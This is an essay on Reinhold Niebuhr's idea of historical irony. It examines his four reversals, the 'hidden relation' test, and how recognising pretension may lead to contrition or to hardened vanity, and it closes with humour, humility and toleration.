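# Contrition, humility and institutional self-criticism as ways out of historical irony

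## What did Niebuhr mean by historical irony?

Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971) was an American Protestant theologian who wrote about politics for most of his life. The son of a German-born pastor, he led a congregation in Detroit from 1915 to 1928 and attacked Henry Ford over the conditions of car workers. He then taught at Union Theological Seminary in New York until 1960. He was a pacifist in the 1920s and for some years a socialist with Marxist leanings. By the 1940s he was arguing for war against the Axis powers, and afterwards for resistance to the Soviet Union. He also composed the well-known Serenity Prayer.

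Christian realism, the school of political thought most closely tied to Niebuhr, starts from the view that pride and self-interest affect everyone, including good people, and that no reform will remove them from politics. Its adherents conclude that justice depends on balancing power against power, and that Christians must take part in this without mistaking the result for the Kingdom of God. According to Religion Online's *The Making of a Christian Realist*, Niebuhr held that the egoism of a class, race or nation is more persistent than that of an individual.

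Niebuhr (1952), in *The Irony of American History*, applied this outlook to his own country at the start of the Cold War. The book grew out of two lecture series, at Westminster College in Fulton, Missouri, in May 1949 and at Northwestern University in January 1951. The United States had come out of the Second World War more powerful than ever, and it now lived under the threat of atomic war. Niebuhr wanted to explain how a nation that thought of itself as innocent had got into that position, and he did not believe that either wickedness or bad luck explained it.

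Niebuhr adopted irony as the framework for *The Irony of American History* late in the writing. Scott Erwin reports in *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr's The Irony of American History* that the first title was *This Nation Under God*, and that Niebuhr told the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. about the new framework only about two months before publication, when most of the text was already written. Niebuhr had been using the idea in print since 1946, but he explicitly defined it in a preface and closing chapter that he added to the lectures, and some of his examples fit the definition better than others.

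### The four reversals

Niebuhr used "irony" to mean a kind of situation, not a tone of voice or a remark that means its opposite. In an ironic situation, people end up with something that contradicts their aims, and the contradiction looks like chance until someone examines it and traces it to a weakness in the people themselves.

Niebuhr himself used a parable from the Gospel of Luke that gives a small, clear example. Two men go to the temple to pray. One is a Pharisee, a member of a Jewish movement known for its careful observance of religious law, and the other is a publican, a tax collector whom his neighbours despise. The Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men and mentions his fasts and tithes. The publican asks only for mercy, and he, not the Pharisee, goes home in God's favour. On Niebuhr's reading, the Pharisee tries and fails to use meticulous legalism to cover frailties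 that he shares with everyone else.

In the preface Niebuhr names four ways in which such a reversal can come about, each with its own cause:

- Virtue becomes vice through a defect hidden in the virtue. The Pharisee's scruples are real, and they turn into contempt for the man standing behind him.
- Strength becomes weakness because it makes the strong vain. As Erwin reads the book, American confidence in Korea left the country unprepared both for fierce resistance from an enemy that looked outmatched and for the charge of imperialism.
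- Security becomes insecurity because people rely on it too much. Niebuhr cites the prophet Isaiah's warning to Babylon, which expected to be "a lady for ever" and would lose husband and children in one day.
- Wisdom becomes folly because the wise do not know where their wisdom stops. Niebuhr had in mind the modern thinkers who expected to manage human beings by methods like those that had worked on physical nature.

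### The hidden relation

A mismatch is ironic only if one part of it helps to cause the other. *Neibuhr and Now Religion Ideology and Politics*, in Crisis Magazine, gives the example of a fat man in a top hat who slips on a banana peel. This is comic, because his dignity has nothing to do with his fall. If he had missed seeing the peel because he had tipped his head back to show off the hat, his dignity would have helped to cause the fall, and an onlooker who noticed this would do more than laugh.

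This is what Niebuhr calls the "hidden relation", and in the last chapter he turns it into a test that one element in the contrast has to be the source of the other. A learned man's ignorance of farming is ironic if his reputation for learning kept him from asking a farmer, but not if the two are unrelated. The Pharisee in the parable meets the test because each fast he keeps gives him another reason to look down on people who do not fast. If he had kept the law strictly and had a bad temper for unrelated reasons, his position would not be ironic.

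The test also applies when someone's fortunes improve. Niebuhr sees no irony in a guilty man who escapes punishment by luck. But when people find recognition in a higher court through the same qualities that made their neighbours despise them, the outcome is as ironic as any fall. The publican, for example, has no record to point to, which is why his neighbours think little of him and also why he asks for mercy.

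Applied strictly, the test rules out more than Niebuhr seems to have noticed. He famously observed that America at the height of its strength was less able to get what it wanted than it had been in its infancy, because the world in which a nation acts grows faster than the nation's strength. That could be true of a perfectly modest nation, since any country that takes on a larger world meets more resistance. The observation is ironic only if, as Niebuhr says elsewhere, Americans had expected to bring history under their control and this expectation made their frustrations worse. Whether it did is a matter of historical evidence, and Niebuhr, who apologised in the preface for his lack of expertise in American history, mostly asserts that it did.

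### Pathos and tragedy

Niebuhr distinguished irony from pathos and tragedy. Pathos is suffering for which the sufferer is not responsible, as in a natural disaster. Tragedy is a wrong or sacrifice that someone consciously chooses for the sake of a good. In irony the person is responsible, but through a weakness he has not noticed rather than a decision he made.

If the Pharisee had caught a fever on the road to the temple, his situation would have been pathetic. If he had knowingly lied under oath to save an innocent fugitive, it would have been tragic, and we might admire him for it. His actual situation is neither, because he did not choose to be contemptuous and nobody made him so.

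A single situation can contain both tragic and ironic elements. Niebuhr calls the threat to use atomic weapons to keep the peace a tragic choice, because the people who make it knowingly risk a terrible evil for a good end. He also finds irony in these weapons, because they are in the hands of a nation that had dreamed of pure virtue and could now act responsibly only by risking guilt. So calling a government's dilemma tragic does not settle whether the government was also caught in an irony of its own making.

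### Pretension

Niebuhr traces every irony to pretension, a claim to more virtue, wisdom or power than one has, usually made without noticing. Pretension differs from hypocrisy because a hypocrite knows he is putting on a show, whereas the Pharisee really does fast and tithe, and believes what he says in his prayer. Niebuhr insists that the virtue in an ironic situation is real, and he thinks anyone who denies it has failed to see the irony. He grants that ancient Israel was a good nation compared with its neighbours. The priests who wanted Christ crucified served, in his view, the purest religion of their day, and he attributes their fanaticism to the mistake good people make of thinking themselves better than they are.

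This is also why irony is hard to see. Someone hostile to the Pharisee sees only a fraud who got what he deserved, while his friends see a devout man who is treated unfairly in the story. Niebuhr thinks only an observer who is critical without being hostile can see the irony, and such observers are rare. The agent himself is the least able to see it, unless he is unusually self-critical. Don Quixote, the hero of Cervantes's novel who sets out to live as a medieval knight, has no idea that he is absurd, but Cervantes lets the reader see it.

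### Self-transcendence

Self-criticism depends on what Niebuhr calls self-transcendence, the ability to look at oneself as an observer would. According to Religion Online's *Existential Anthropology*, he ranked human freedom in levels. People stand outside nature when they make tools, rise higher when they form general concepts and know that they are doing so, and reach the highest level in self-consciousness, when they stand outside themselves.

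Niebuhr (1955), in *The Self and the Dramas of History*, describes a conversation that goes on inside every person. Sometimes it is between the self that is busy with its duties and affections and the self that watches it being busy. Niebuhr insists that a healthy person has one self with two points of focus, not two selves, so the observer is never neutral. It accuses, excuses, pities and glorifies the self.

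The Pharisee is capable of self-transcendence. He steps back from his own life, compares it with the lives of others and judges it admirable. In the King James translation he "prayed thus with himself", which is close to Niebuhr's inner dialogue. His example shows that the capacity to observe oneself is necessary but not sufficient for seeing one's own pretension. Niebuhr doubted that nations had even this capacity in any developed form. He wrote that they have only "inchoate organs of self-criticism", though individual citizens may see an irony in which their country is caught.

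### Creatures who are also creators

Pretension, on this account, is a mistake about what sort of being one is. People are creators who remake nature, found cities and change the course of events. They are also creatures with limited knowledge, mixed motives and short lives, inside a history they did not start. Niebuhr explains irony in human life generally by saying that people remember they are creators and forget they are creatures. The Pharisee has made something of himself by effort, and he wrongly thinks that the effort has lifted him out of the class of "other men".

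Niebuhr tries to show that this is not a warning against ambition by contrasting the God of the Bible with Zeus in Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound*. Zeus is jealous because Prometheus has given human beings the arts of civilisation. In such a world, every achievement is an offence, and human life is tragic from the start. The God of the Bible, as Niebuhr reads it, is jealous too, but he has granted human beings dominion over nature, and he objects only when they refuse to recognise any limit. According to Religion Online's *Man the Sinner*, Niebuhr holds that finiteness is good and that sin lies in trying to escape it.

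Two difficulties remain. Niebuhr admits that nobody can draw the limits sharply, so nobody can say in advance exactly where justified confidence turns into pretension. He is also inconsistent about how much of the trouble people could avoid. He writes that a person could ideally be creative without being destructive, but also that a denial of human limits has infected all human action since Adam and Eve. Martin Marty (2001), in *The Relevance of Niebuhrian Irony*, written a month after the September 11 attacks, took the more pessimistic view. He paraphrases Niebuhr as saying that there is always enough vice in our virtue and enough ignorance in our knowledge for some of what we do to go wrong, partly through our own agency. If "always" is right, people can hope to reduce their ironies but never to be rid of them. Marty added that none of this excuses inaction, which is certainly faithful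 to Niebuhr.

### Does the idea need a God, or a plot?

A reviewer in Partisan Review (1952) thought Niebuhr's whole scheme rested on a confusion. Pathos, tragedy and irony are terms from the theatre, where a playwright has composed the plot. If history has no plot, nobody can say whether a run of events is ironic or just senseless. Niebuhr could answer that history does have an author, but that would persuade only readers who share his faith.

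The objection is a good one against reading all of history this way, and Niebuhr partly concedes it. He thinks any fair observer can recognise some ironies, but that using the category consistently depends on a "governing faith or world view". The objection is much weaker against a single case. To call the Pharisee's fall ironic, one has to show that his opinion of himself helped to cause it, and that can be true or false without a playwright. Erwin, who regards the book as fundamentally theological, still grants that Niebuhr never adequately explained why someone who borrowed the ironic view without the Christianity would fail. Many people did borrow from him in this way. The philosopher Sidney Hook claimed in 1956 that none of Niebuhr's positions on the great political questions depended on his theology.

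### What awareness does to an irony

The same critic in Partisan Review pointed out that irony, unlike pathos and tragedy, depends on the person not seeing it, which gives it a practical use the other two lack. A man with a fever does not recover by learning that he has one, and the man who lied under oath knew what he was doing all along. But if the Pharisee understood that his gratitude for his own goodness was what was wrong with him, he could not go on offering the same prayer in the same spirit. He would have to give up the pretension or, as Niebuhr also feared, cling to it more desperately.

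In the preface, Niebuhr writes that an ironic situation "must dissolve" once men or nations become aware of their complicity in it. In the last chapter, he writes more cautiously that this awareness "tends to dissolve" it.

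## Why should recognising an irony dissolve it?

Niebuhr never set out his reasoning in steps, but the preface and last chapter of *The Irony of American History* together supply them:

1. A person or nation gets a result that contradicts its aims.
2. The result depends partly on a pretension that the person or nation has not noticed.
3. The person or nation becomes aware of the pretension and of its part in the result.
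4. It cannot go on holding the pretension in the old, unthinking way. It either gives the pretension up, which is contrition, or defends it more fiercely than before.
5. Either way the irony is over. Contrition weakens or removes the pretension, and a desperate defence turns the irony into what Niebuhr calls "pure evil".

Suppose the Pharisee realises, as he leaves the temple, that his fasting has led him to despise his neighbour. He may go back and pray as the tax collector did. Or he may find the thought unbearable, double his fasts and campaign to keep tax collectors out of the temple. He is then worse than before, because he is using his religion to protect himself from the contempt he has glimpsed in himself.

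Niebuhr's example of the fierce defence is Soviet communism, which began with dreams of justice and produced a tyranny. By 1952, he thought, communists were trying more and more desperately to hide this contrast by proving that the tyranny was democracy and that their imperialism would bring universal peace. He does not explain the word "pure". Since he thinks every irony contains some real virtue, he may mean that none is left, and that the agent now cares about seeming just and no longer about justice.

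The example is awkward because the communists may not have recognised anything. In his first chapter, Niebuhr compares communism to a Don Quixote who imagines that he is free of illusions. The essay in Crisis Magazine likewise holds that Soviet leaders sincerely wanted peace as they defined it, and that their exaggerated claims hid the irony of their situation from them. If so, step 3 never happened. One could suppose instead that they were half aware, since people rarely work so hard to cover a contrast they haven't noticed at all. But then fury comes from seeing part of the truth and refusing to look at the rest, which is not quite what the preface claims.

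### The accused nation

The last chapter gives a fuller example. In 1952 America was rich and powerful, and much of the poorer world accused it of injustice. Niebuhr thought Americans were less virtuous than they pretended to be, but he rejected the Marxist charge that their good fortune itself proved their guilt. He then considered how a nation in this position might respond.

A nation that does not recognise the irony of its situation may attribute every accusation to the malice of a neighbour or an enemy. Its citizens know that they mean well, hear others call them oppressors, and see no connection between the two. Niebuhr expects them to despair at the confusion of human affairs or to hate their accusers.

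Alternatively, a sense that some higher judgment applies to them may lead them to ask what they did to invite the charge. They need not accept the charge as it stands. They may find that confidence in their own justice has led them to make unjust demands on their friends, and they can moderate both the confidence and the demands.

An accusation can be unfair and still have what Niebuhr calls a "covert relation" to the facts. In a line that Crisis Magazine quotes, he wrote that whenever Americans pointed to their prosperity to prove the virtue of their way of life, their detractors used it as proof of American guilt. Inferring guilt from wealth is a mistake, but the Americans had already made an equally bad inference from wealth to virtue, which invited everyone else to treat prosperity as moral evidence. A government that understood this could stop citing its wealth as proof of virtue without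 admitting that the wealth was stolen.

This idea is easy to abuse. If every unfair charge might have a hidden basis, an accuser can treat any denial as further proof of vanity. Niebuhr's own test, if people apply it, guards against this by requiring someone to show that the pretension of the accused helped to produce the charge. Some charges are simply malicious. A nation also cannot become contrite just by agreeing with its critics, since Niebuhr thought that accusers have blind spots too. He writes that people who suffer from the arrogance of others wrongly blame it on the peculiar malice of their oppressors and overlook the root of the same evil in themselves.

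The example also differs from the preface, in which people first become aware of their complicity and then choose between contrition and a more desperate vanity. In the last chapter, the nation that ends in hatred fails to see its complicity and notices only that its good intentions and its bad reputation don't match. I think the last chapter is more plausible here, because someone who notices such a mismatch and finds nothing in himself to explain it could easily become bitter.

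Crisis Magazine suggests that forgiveness explains why some people look further and others don't. Someone who believes forgiveness is impossible dare not admit a wrong, because nothing would be left of him afterwards. On this reading, the communists could not repent because they recognised no judge beyond the historical process that was supposed to vindicate them. Erwin finds a related thought in Niebuhr's earlier writing, where ironic laughter turns bitter unless faith in God's love supports it. A secular reader can accept a weaker version, that people find it easier to look for their own faults when admitting one would not ruin them.

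### Does the harm end, or only the ignorance?

The preface's claim that recognising an irony must dissolve it is true by definition. Niebuhr defines irony by an unconscious weakness, so a situation stops being ironic once the people in it become conscious of the weakness, even if nothing else changes. This is the only sense in which "must" can be defended, and it does not establish whether anyone is better off.

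In the last chapter, "tends to dissolve" means that people who see their own vanity will usually moderate it, and that the trouble it caused will then lessen. This is a claim about how people behave, so it could be false, and the argument is useful only if it is true.

Niebuhr himself gives a strong reason to doubt that recognising an irony dissolves it. He opens his second chapter by attacking the modern belief that people who learn to judge human affairs objectively as observers can be equally objective about their own actions. He calls this belief absurd and says every practical statesman knows better. If he is right, a president could see his nation's pretensions clearly when reading history and still act on them in office.

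Niebuhr could reply that contrition involves more than accurate observation, because a contrite person accepts a judgment on himself as well as making one. That seems right to me, but it means that recognition alone does not dissolve the irony. It gives people an opportunity for contrition, which they may not take.

Even contrition may leave much of the harm in place. After the Second World War the victorious democracies encouraged Japan to adopt a constitution committing it to permanent pacifism. Less than five years later, on Niebuhr's account, they had to ask Japan to rearm and join them against a new enemy. If American officials had repented of thinking they could abolish militarism by law, Japan would still have had the pacifist article in its constitution. Likewise, a government that admitted in 1951 that it had been overconfident in Korea would still have had an army there.

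The Pharisee is an easier case, because his contempt is both part of his pretension and most of the harm it does. If he gives up the pretension, little is left to repair. In general, giving up a pretension ends only the harm it is still causing, and any other harm has to be dealt with separately.

People may also be able to end the harm without contrition. Erwin reports that the philosopher Morton White, reviewing the book in 1952, asked why acknowledging ironic failures should require anyone to accept Christian doctrines about history. White thought people would do better to rely on reason and proceed by trial and error. The reversal over Japan looks like an example of ending harm without contrition. Events forced the victors to change their policy, and Niebuhr does not suggest that they repented.

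Niebuhr's best answer would be that a nation that corrects a mistake but keeps its high opinion of itself will soon make another of the same kind. That may well be true, but to establish it he would have to compare nations that only corrected their errors with nations that also gave up the pretensions behind them, which he does not attempt.

### Seeing the vanity and carrying on

Niebuhr's definitions seem to offer two descriptions of someone who sees the pretension and carries on anyway. His choice is tragic if he knowingly does evil for the sake of some good, and he is a cynic if he recognises no standard above his own advantage.

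Niebuhr (1944), in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, had already described the "moral cynics", or children of darkness, who know no law beyond their own will and interest. The children of light believe that self-interest should come under the discipline of a higher law. But as Sabella points out in *The Wisdom of the Serpent and the Harmlessness of the Dove*, Niebuhr undermines this division from the first chapter. The children of light fail to notice how their own interests corrupt their account of the higher law, which makes them the sort of people who get caught in ironies.

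A critic in Partisan Review (1956) protested that there is nothing wrong with being a child of light, since acting morally means trying to bring self-interest under a universal law. Niebuhr could agree, because the trouble starts when the idealist assumes he has succeeded.

Suppose a government with atomic weapons has always thought of itself as innocent. It comes to see that this innocence was a pretension, but keeps the weapons. If it keeps them because it believes the alternative would be worse, and stops claiming to have clean hands, its choice is tragic by Niebuhr's definition. If it goes on claiming innocence because the claim is useful, and pursues only its own advantage, it has become cynical. An outsider may find it hard to tell the difference, because the government keeps the weapons in both cases and a cynical government has every reason to describe its choices as tragic.

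Some people fit neither description. The Pharisee might know that he despises the tax collector, regret it every evening and do it again the next day. He is not tragic, because he isn't sacrificing anything for a higher good, and he is not a cynic, because he fully accepts the law he breaks. Nor is he contrite in Niebuhr's sense, since he has given nothing up, and he shows no fury. I suspect that this is a very common result of self-knowledge, and step 4 does not allow for it. Niebuhr might say that such a person will eventually repent or harden, but that is an empirical claim for which he gives little evidence.

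### Who can see an irony?

Someone has to see the irony before awareness of it can have any effect, but hostile and friendly observers misjudge a nation much as they misjudge the Pharisee. America's enemies might laugh bitterly at the failure of its good intentions, but they could not admit that the intentions had been good. Its admirers would blame the failure on bad luck or ingratitude.

Niebuhr's exception for unusually self-critical participants matters here, because only they can dissolve an irony from the inside.

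Marty (1984), in *Irony (fig.) and (lit.) in Modern American Religion*, found some participants of this kind among American Protestants from 1893 to 1920. Those later called fundamentalists wanted to establish one authoritative orthodoxy, based on a Bible without errors. They then saw themselves fighting one another over many incompatible versions of it. Their awareness does not seem to have dissolved much of the irony. Marty writes that whenever an aggressive fundamentalism reappears, as it did in the 1920s and 1980s, he is ready to see new ironies begin.

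An observer can also go wrong by feeling superior. The historian Hayden White wanted historians to give up the ironic view of the past because he thought it caused the scepticism and pessimism in modern historical writing. Marty replied that Niebuhr's kind of irony works differently. Marty borrowed the term "humane irony" from the historian Richard Reinitz for irony in which the observer still sympathises with people who have to act. Its model is Niebuhr's God, who laughs at human pretensions "without being hostile to human aspirations". Marty warned that historians who adopt a godlike viewpoint themselves would be heading for ironies on a grand scale.

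Neither Niebuhr nor his later readers exempt him from this danger. The Christian Century's *Reading The Irony of American History 70 years later* discusses what we can learn about our own blind spots from his.

The observer's attitude may also affect whether the accused accepts the criticism. If the observer denies that there was any virtue, the accused has a sound reason to reject the accusation, and may reject the true part along with the false. An observer who grants that the virtue was real removes that reason. Niebuhr doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows naturally from his claims that the virtue in an irony is genuine and that unjust charges make people defensive.

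### Is the pattern only in the observer's eye?

If so few people can see ironies, perhaps those few are imagining them. Niebuhr himself raises this worry at the start of his last chapter. When a patient taking a Rorschach test sees an elephant or a butterfly in an inkblot, the psychiatrist learns about the patient, not the blot. Similarly, history contains so many events that a determined observer could find almost any pattern in it. Marty quotes the critic D. C. Muecke, who held that irony, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder.

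Niebuhr admits that historical judgments have a subjective element, but he denies that this makes them all equally arbitrary. A pattern is arbitrary if it distorts the facts, or if it rests on a correlation so accidental that only someone with a special interest would find it significant. His example is a politician who compared the communist world's population in 1932 with its population in 1950 and concluded that the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, had helped communism to spread. The population had risen enormously, mainly because of China, but the comparison gives no reason to think that Roosevelt's reforms contributed to the rise.

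This deals with the politician, but it helps little when two fair-minded historians disagree. Niebuhr's requirement that one part of an irony be the source of the other helps more, because it lets us ask whether the bad result would have happened without the pretension. The answer may be uncertain, but it doesn't depend on the observer's taste.

Some of the patterns Niebuhr identifies do badly on this test. He finds a "double irony" in America's enemy holding more extreme versions of America's own illusions about mastering history. He traces this striking resemblance to ideas that liberals and communists shared, but he does not show that American vanity produced Soviet communism, so a reader who sees only a resemblance has not missed anything.

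Marty says that if everything is ironic, the word "irony" has no use. He would not normally apply it to the victims of the Irish potato famines, and he looks for irony mainly among people whose resources encouraged them to form illusions and gave them the power to act on those illusions.

### Three obstacles

Niebuhr thought that nations would find it hard to reach the awareness his argument requires. He lists three difficulties:

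- Nations have only weak means of self-criticism, which makes them complacent and self-righteous. He thought that American culture made this worse by dividing the world into good and bad nations according to their devotion to "liberty".
- America faced an enemy even more self-righteous than itself. Unjust charges hurt, and people who are hurt find it difficult to admit that their virtues are ambiguous.
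- Events were urgent. People in the middle of a struggle have neither the leisure nor the inclination to look for irony in their own history.

A self-righteous enemy is a special problem because it pushes people towards fury as well as keeping them from seeing clearly. Niebuhr observed that a frantic anti-communism could come to resemble communism in its hatefulness, even though the two creeds had little in common. He also described how American statesmen had to keep proving to the public that they hated the enemy enough, and could do so only by disowning the careful distinctions they needed to oppose that enemy well.

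Leo Tolstoy wrote an ironic account of Napoleon's invasion of Russia half a century after it happened. Niebuhr doubts that Tolstoy could have written it, or that his readers could have borne it, amid the urgency of the war. Tolstoy went further, and thought that a good commander ought to be a limited man who is firmly convinced that what he is doing is very important, because only then will he be brave. If that is true, pretension is sometimes an advantage, and a leader who sees through his own side's claims may fight less well.

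Niebuhr thought Tolstoy too pessimistic and cited as evidence Abraham Lincoln, who led the Union through the Civil War while aware of the pretence in the idealism of both sides. A single example, especially that of the man Niebuhr considered the greatest American president, shows that this is possible but not that it is likely. Niebuhr himself called the task "difficult but not impossible".

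## What do humour, humility and contrition each contribute?

Niebuhr thought that people often begin to move from complacency to repentance by laughing at themselves. In "Humour and Faith", a sermon collected in *Discerning the Signs of the Times* (Niebuhr, 1946), he explained how laughter can prepare someone for contrition and why it cannot take contrition's place.

His text is a verse of the second Psalm in which God laughs at rebellious kings. He calls it the only place in the Bible where God laughs, overlooking Psalms 37 and 59, but he is right that Scripture contains little humour. He explains this by saying that humour and faith both respond to incongruity, or things that don't fit together. Humour suits superficial incongruities, while faith has to deal with those that threaten life's meaning, such as the fact that a creature who can think about eternity is going to die.

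### The proud man on the ice

Niebuhr thinks a dignified man who slips on the ice is funny but a boy who slips is not, because onlookers feel that the man's fall justly rebukes his dignity. This connection between dignity and fall is looser than the "hidden relation" Niebuhr later required of irony, so a good joke about a proud man is not evidence that his pride did any harm.

When we laugh at other people's foibles, according to Niebuhr, we both judge and forgive them. We would not laugh at a colleague's vanity if we thought it proper or dangerous. He recommends this kind of laughter to anyone who has to organise other people, but it fails once the fault is serious. A parent can laugh at a small child's jealousy, but if the child does real harm, kind laughter is indulgent and condemning laughter is merely bitter. The parent must then judge and forgive in earnest, which Niebuhr thinks people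 can do only if they suffer under the judgment they impose.

Niebuhr sees the same limit in politics. Some people had believed that ridicule could defeat Hitler and Mussolini. He grants that satire has helped to discredit dying regimes, and that *Don Quixote* contributed to the decline of feudalism, but he denies that laughter alone has ever destroyed a great seat of power.

### Laughing at oneself

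Niebuhr calls the sense of humour a by-product of self-transcendence. He points out that children often laugh from high spirits but cannot laugh at themselves until they are about five or six. An adult who steps back from himself sees a rather small creature who acts as if he were the centre of everything.

The Pharisee had self-transcendence without humour. If he had caught himself listing his fasts to God and laughed, he would have begun to doubt, without much pain, that he was as impressive as he had thought. This is why Niebuhr calls laughter a "vestibule to the temple of confession".

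But so far the Pharisee would have noticed only his own absurdity, and not the tax collector. For Niebuhr, contrition begins when people see that their preoccupation with themselves harms others, because someone who insists on more than his share of attention deprives his neighbours of theirs. Once the Pharisee sees this, he should stop laughing. If he still treats his contempt as an endearing weakness, his laughter has become what Niebuhr calls an "instrument of irresponsibility".

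Laughing at oneself can lead either to contrition or to cynicism, and nobody can tell which from the laughter alone. A politician who jokes about his own vanity may be on the way to giving it up, or he may have found that audiences will forgive it if he mentions it first. Niebuhr offers no rule for deciding when a fault has become too serious to laugh at, saying only that someone who recognises the depth of the evil will know that it is no laughing matter.

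Niebuhr also describes laughter that comes after repentance. People who know they are sinners and believe God has forgiven them no longer have to pretend to be better than they are. He had noticed that the saintliest people often have a humorous glint in their eyes. Their laughter differs from the Pharisee's first laugh because they have already faced the harm and are not joking to make it seem smaller. They also have no reputation to protect. A secular reader could accept at least this much, since most people know the relief of no longer keeping up a false impression.

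### Judgment from outside

Contrition includes an awareness of "being judged from beyond ourselves", which Niebuhr thinks self-mockery cannot supply. He quotes St Paul, who wrote that he knew nothing against himself and that his judge was the Lord. Niebuhr takes Paul to be describing everyone. A person can condemn what he has done, but Niebuhr says that in an ultimate sense "the self never knows anything against itself".

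His argument, with one or two steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. A man condemns something that he did yesterday.
2. To condemn it, he has to trust himself to apply the right standard.
3. He therefore assumes that the self who is judging today is good, and puts all the blame on the self who acted yesterday.
4. But yesterday's act came from an excessive devotion to himself, which he may still have, and which may be affecting his judgment now.
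5. So he can judge his sins, but he cannot judge himself as a sinner. The judgment has to come from someone else.

Suppose the Pharisee returns to the temple the next day, ashamed of his contempt, and thanks God that he is not like the man who prayed there yesterday. He is right that yesterday's prayer was contemptuous, but he has repeated it almost word for word, with his former self in place of the tax collector.

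Niebuhr defends the idea more fully in his largest theological work, *The Nature and Destiny of Man*. *Niebuhr on Revelation*, Ogden's notes on that book, quotes him as saying that people everywhere experience a judgment on them, yet find no point within their own lives high enough for it to come from. Niebuhr rejects two common explanations of conscience, that it is fear of social disapproval and that it is a person's "best self" correcting the rest, because people have an uneasy conscience at every level of moral achievement, including the highest. If the best self were the judge, it ought to be able to acquit itself.

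Self-criticism is never complete, because whoever criticises the judge becomes a new judge whom nobody has yet criticised. This does not mean that people can learn nothing about their present faults. Someone who has been confident and wrong three days in a row has good reason to suspect himself on the fourth, and he is then suspecting a lasting disposition as well as three separate acts. He may become proud of this suspicion, and would then need to suspect his pride too.

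It also does not follow that only God can be the outside judge. The tax collector might have told the Pharisee a good deal about himself. Niebuhr would answer that human critics have their own interests and vanities. They do, but a critic with different vanities may still see what the accused cannot. Human judgment is partial and varies in quality, and it is harder to say whether a secular body could rely on it alone.

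Ogden objects that several other religions could claim equally well what Niebuhr claims for biblical faith. He also thinks Niebuhr has misidentified the problem. In Ogden's view, people can pass judgment on themselves, but they fail to act on what they know when they reflect. That would describe the man who regrets his contempt every evening and repeats it every morning, since he already knows what a judge would tell him.

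Niebuhr did not think believing in a divine judge was enough, either. In another passage that Ogden quotes, he warns Christians that people who have never heard of Christ may repent more genuinely than those who have. Christians who forget this, he says, turn their faith into "a new vehicle of pride".

People who are told that they are sinners through and through may also conclude that it hardly matters what they do. William Temple, later Archbishop of Canterbury, teased Niebuhr about this after a student conference. Time's *Niebuhr v. Sin* printed Temple's limerick about a young man who listens to Niebuhr, decides that he cannot do right, and resolves to find the best sin available and commit it. Niebuhr answers this worry in the sermon, where he says that we still have to judge our actions by our own lights. The Pharisee can know that contempt is worse than kindness, but he cannot infer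 from being right about this that he is a good man.

### What is there to be humble about?

Contrition concerns particular faults and happens at particular times, while humility is a standing attitude. In *Discerning a Christian Realism for Today*, a thesis on humility in Niebuhr's journalism, Lambert (2004) points out that Niebuhr never specifically defined the term. Niebuhr applied it to at least three things: what people know, why they act, and how much they demand from others.

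Humility about knowledge begins with recognizing that everyone sees history from a position within it. In the title sermon of his 1946 collection, Niebuhr compares historical judgment with weather forecasting. A forecaster may be wrong, but he rarely has a personal reason to misread the sky. When people judge a rival or an enemy, Niebuhr thinks, their fears and ambitions direct their reasoning. This bias can extend even to the dead, since Americans' party loyalties still influenced how they judged Hamilton and Jefferson.

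Ignorance of this kind is nobody's fault, and wider knowledge can reduce it, but dishonesty about motives is different. Niebuhr says that a course in aesthetics will not correct a woman who underrates a rival's beauty. He thinks people usually deceive themselves while deceiving others, and so come to believe in the ideal intentions they display.

Niebuhr found an example of humility about motives in the treason trial of Marshal Pétain, who had headed the French government that collaborated with Nazi Germany. Some witnesses said that Pétain's actions had harmed France but would not say that he had consciously betrayed it. Niebuhr thought the evidence favoured those who accused Pétain of deliberately pursuing his own ambitions, but he still praised the witnesses' restraint, because nobody can be certain about another person's motives and people are perhaps least certain about their own. The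 example shows that people can be humble about motives and still state firmly what harm was done.

A person could be well informed and honest with himself and still ask for too much. Humility about claims means recognising that one's own needs are not more important than other people's just because they are one's own. Niebuhr says that asking for too much defrauds the neighbour, so this fault is the one most closely connected with contrition. The Pharisee might admit that he cannot see into the tax collector's heart, and even suspect that he himself fasts to be admired, while still expecting the best place in the temple.

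### From humility to toleration

Niebuhr based his defence of toleration mainly on humility about knowledge, though he thought pride made people need it. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr (1949) argued that Protestants attacked the collective arrogance of the Catholic Church but produced an individual arrogance that was just as bad. He quoted the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who complained that once the Bible was in English, every boy and wench who could read thought they spoke with God Almighty.

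The reformers taught that God accepts people through faith while they are still imperfect, a doctrine that should have prevented their intolerance. Niebuhr points out in *Nature and Destiny* that imperfect people must also have imperfect knowledge, including knowledge of what the Bible means. The reformers failed to draw this conclusion, although the variety of their own interpretations was evidence for it. He says their intolerance proved their theory of human pride both correct and "ineffective". To do any good, the theory had to "enter into the heart" and break the pride of those who held it.

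In the chapter "Having, and Not Having, the Truth", Niebuhr argued that a believer can act on what he takes to be true while remembering that he holds it as a limited and self-interested person. The believer can also extend to opponents the forbearance that he needs from them. Niebuhr compared this toleration to forgiveness, which people can offer only if they are not too sure of their own virtue. He doubted that people could escape claims to final truth by giving up religion. He wrote that secular critics who conclude that all ladders to heaven are dangerous end by building ladders of their own or by losing any standpoint from which to question such claims.

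In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr applied this to democracy. Moral cynics cannot sustain toleration, and idealists may be no better at it. Emirates Economist's *Democracy and Religious Humility* (2005) quotes his warning that democracy is in danger from idealists who profess different ideals but are each convinced that their own are perfect. Each group then treats compromise as betrayal. Niebuhr concluded that democracy needs "religious humility" as well as devotion to moral ideals.

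In the foreword, Niebuhr notes that pessimists about human nature have often called for a strong ruler to keep order without applying their pessimism to the ruler. Because power makes people more inclined to injustice, he wanted checks on whoever held it rather than relying on humility alone. A humble citizen should accept such checks on himself for the same reason.

*The importance of "having" the truth* (2001), a critique in the journal Theology Today, classes this as a fallibilist theory of toleration, meaning one that bases toleration on the fact that people can be wrong. A familiar weakness of such theories is that people who doubt their own judgment may defer to an authority that persecutes, while people who have no doubts may still tolerate others out of respect for their consciences. So humility about knowledge is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for toleration.

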